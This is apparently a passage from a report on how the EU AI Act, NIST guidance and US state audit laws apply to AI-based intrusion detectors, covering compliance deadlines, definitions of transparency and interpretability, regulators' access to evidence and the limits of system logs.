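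The date when Article 86 takes effect is less certain. An Austrian government guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), listed it as 2 August 2026, and the postponement covers a different chapter of the Act. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so people probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

A system already on the market before its deadline comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have to comply even without such a change, by a deadline that the original Act set at 2 August 2030. Security vendors retrain often, so it matters whether a new model counts as a significant change of design. If it does not, a product could keep its exemption while its behaviour changes every month.

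### NIST's voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for firms. In the framework, transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user.

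For the 02:47 alert, transparency would include knowing which model version gave the score of 0.91. Explainability would cover how start time and byte count raised the score. Interpretability would mean understanding that the score suggests data theft and that it depends on a correct clock. NIST uses "interpretability" for the meaning of an output in context, whereas many researchers use it for models simple enough to read. A vendor who promises an interpretable detector should say which meaning they intend. The framework also cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure.

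NIST gives more specific guidance in its Cyber AI Profile, issued as a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A firm with a learned intrusion detector has to consider the first two together, because the detector is both a defence and a possible target. The profile describes outcomes to aim for but sets no minimum level for compliance, and it becomes binding only if something else, such as a purchase contract, requires it.

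### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies behind the most advanced AI models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 concerns the auditors of AI systems. Neither is aimed at ordinary intrusion detectors. A firm that buys a security agent built on a frontier model might learn something from an Illinois audit of the model's developer, but would still have to test the agent with the firm's own tools, permissions and alerts.

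### Evidence or documents

The AI Act gives public authorities much better access to evidence than it gives anyone else. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can obtain full access to a high-risk system's documentation and datasets where they need it. They can also demand source code if it is necessary and other tests have proved insufficient. An authority could therefore run its own check for the start-time shortcut. An auditor hired by a customer has no such power and might see only the instructions for use.

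Even the authorities begin with documents that the provider wrote. For most systems in Annex III, the provider also carries out the required assessment without an outside body. The Omnibus loosened some of the paperwork requirements. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for monitoring systems after sale, and will instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027. Providers who claim that a listed system is not high-risk must still register it, but with less information. That claim deserves an outside check because it frees the provider from the other high-risk duties.

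*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed system logs are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and model versions does not capture. If an analyst approves an agent's request to disconnect a computer, the log may show her click but not whether the agent had given her the backup schedule. It would help to record what she saw, though recording everything she did would amount to close surveillance of her work.

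Documents can still be useful evidence, especially when the provider wrote them before anything went wrong. If the file states that the vendor tested the detector at all hours, but the test data contain only night-time attacks, an authority can show that the statement is false. Article 99 allows fines for giving authorities misleading information, so a false statement in the file is riskier for the provider than one in a brochure.

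Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the Omnibus mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to gain time. The cost of compliance is a fair objection to long documents that nobody will check, but a weaker one to logs, version records and tables of training data, which a competent vendor needs for debugging anyway.

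Because technical standards are missing, a provider has little guidance on how much documentation is enough, and an authority has no agreed measure of "appropriate" accuracy. The authority can check that a provider met a target of 95% recall, but the provider will have chosen the target, the false-positive rate and the attacks in the test.
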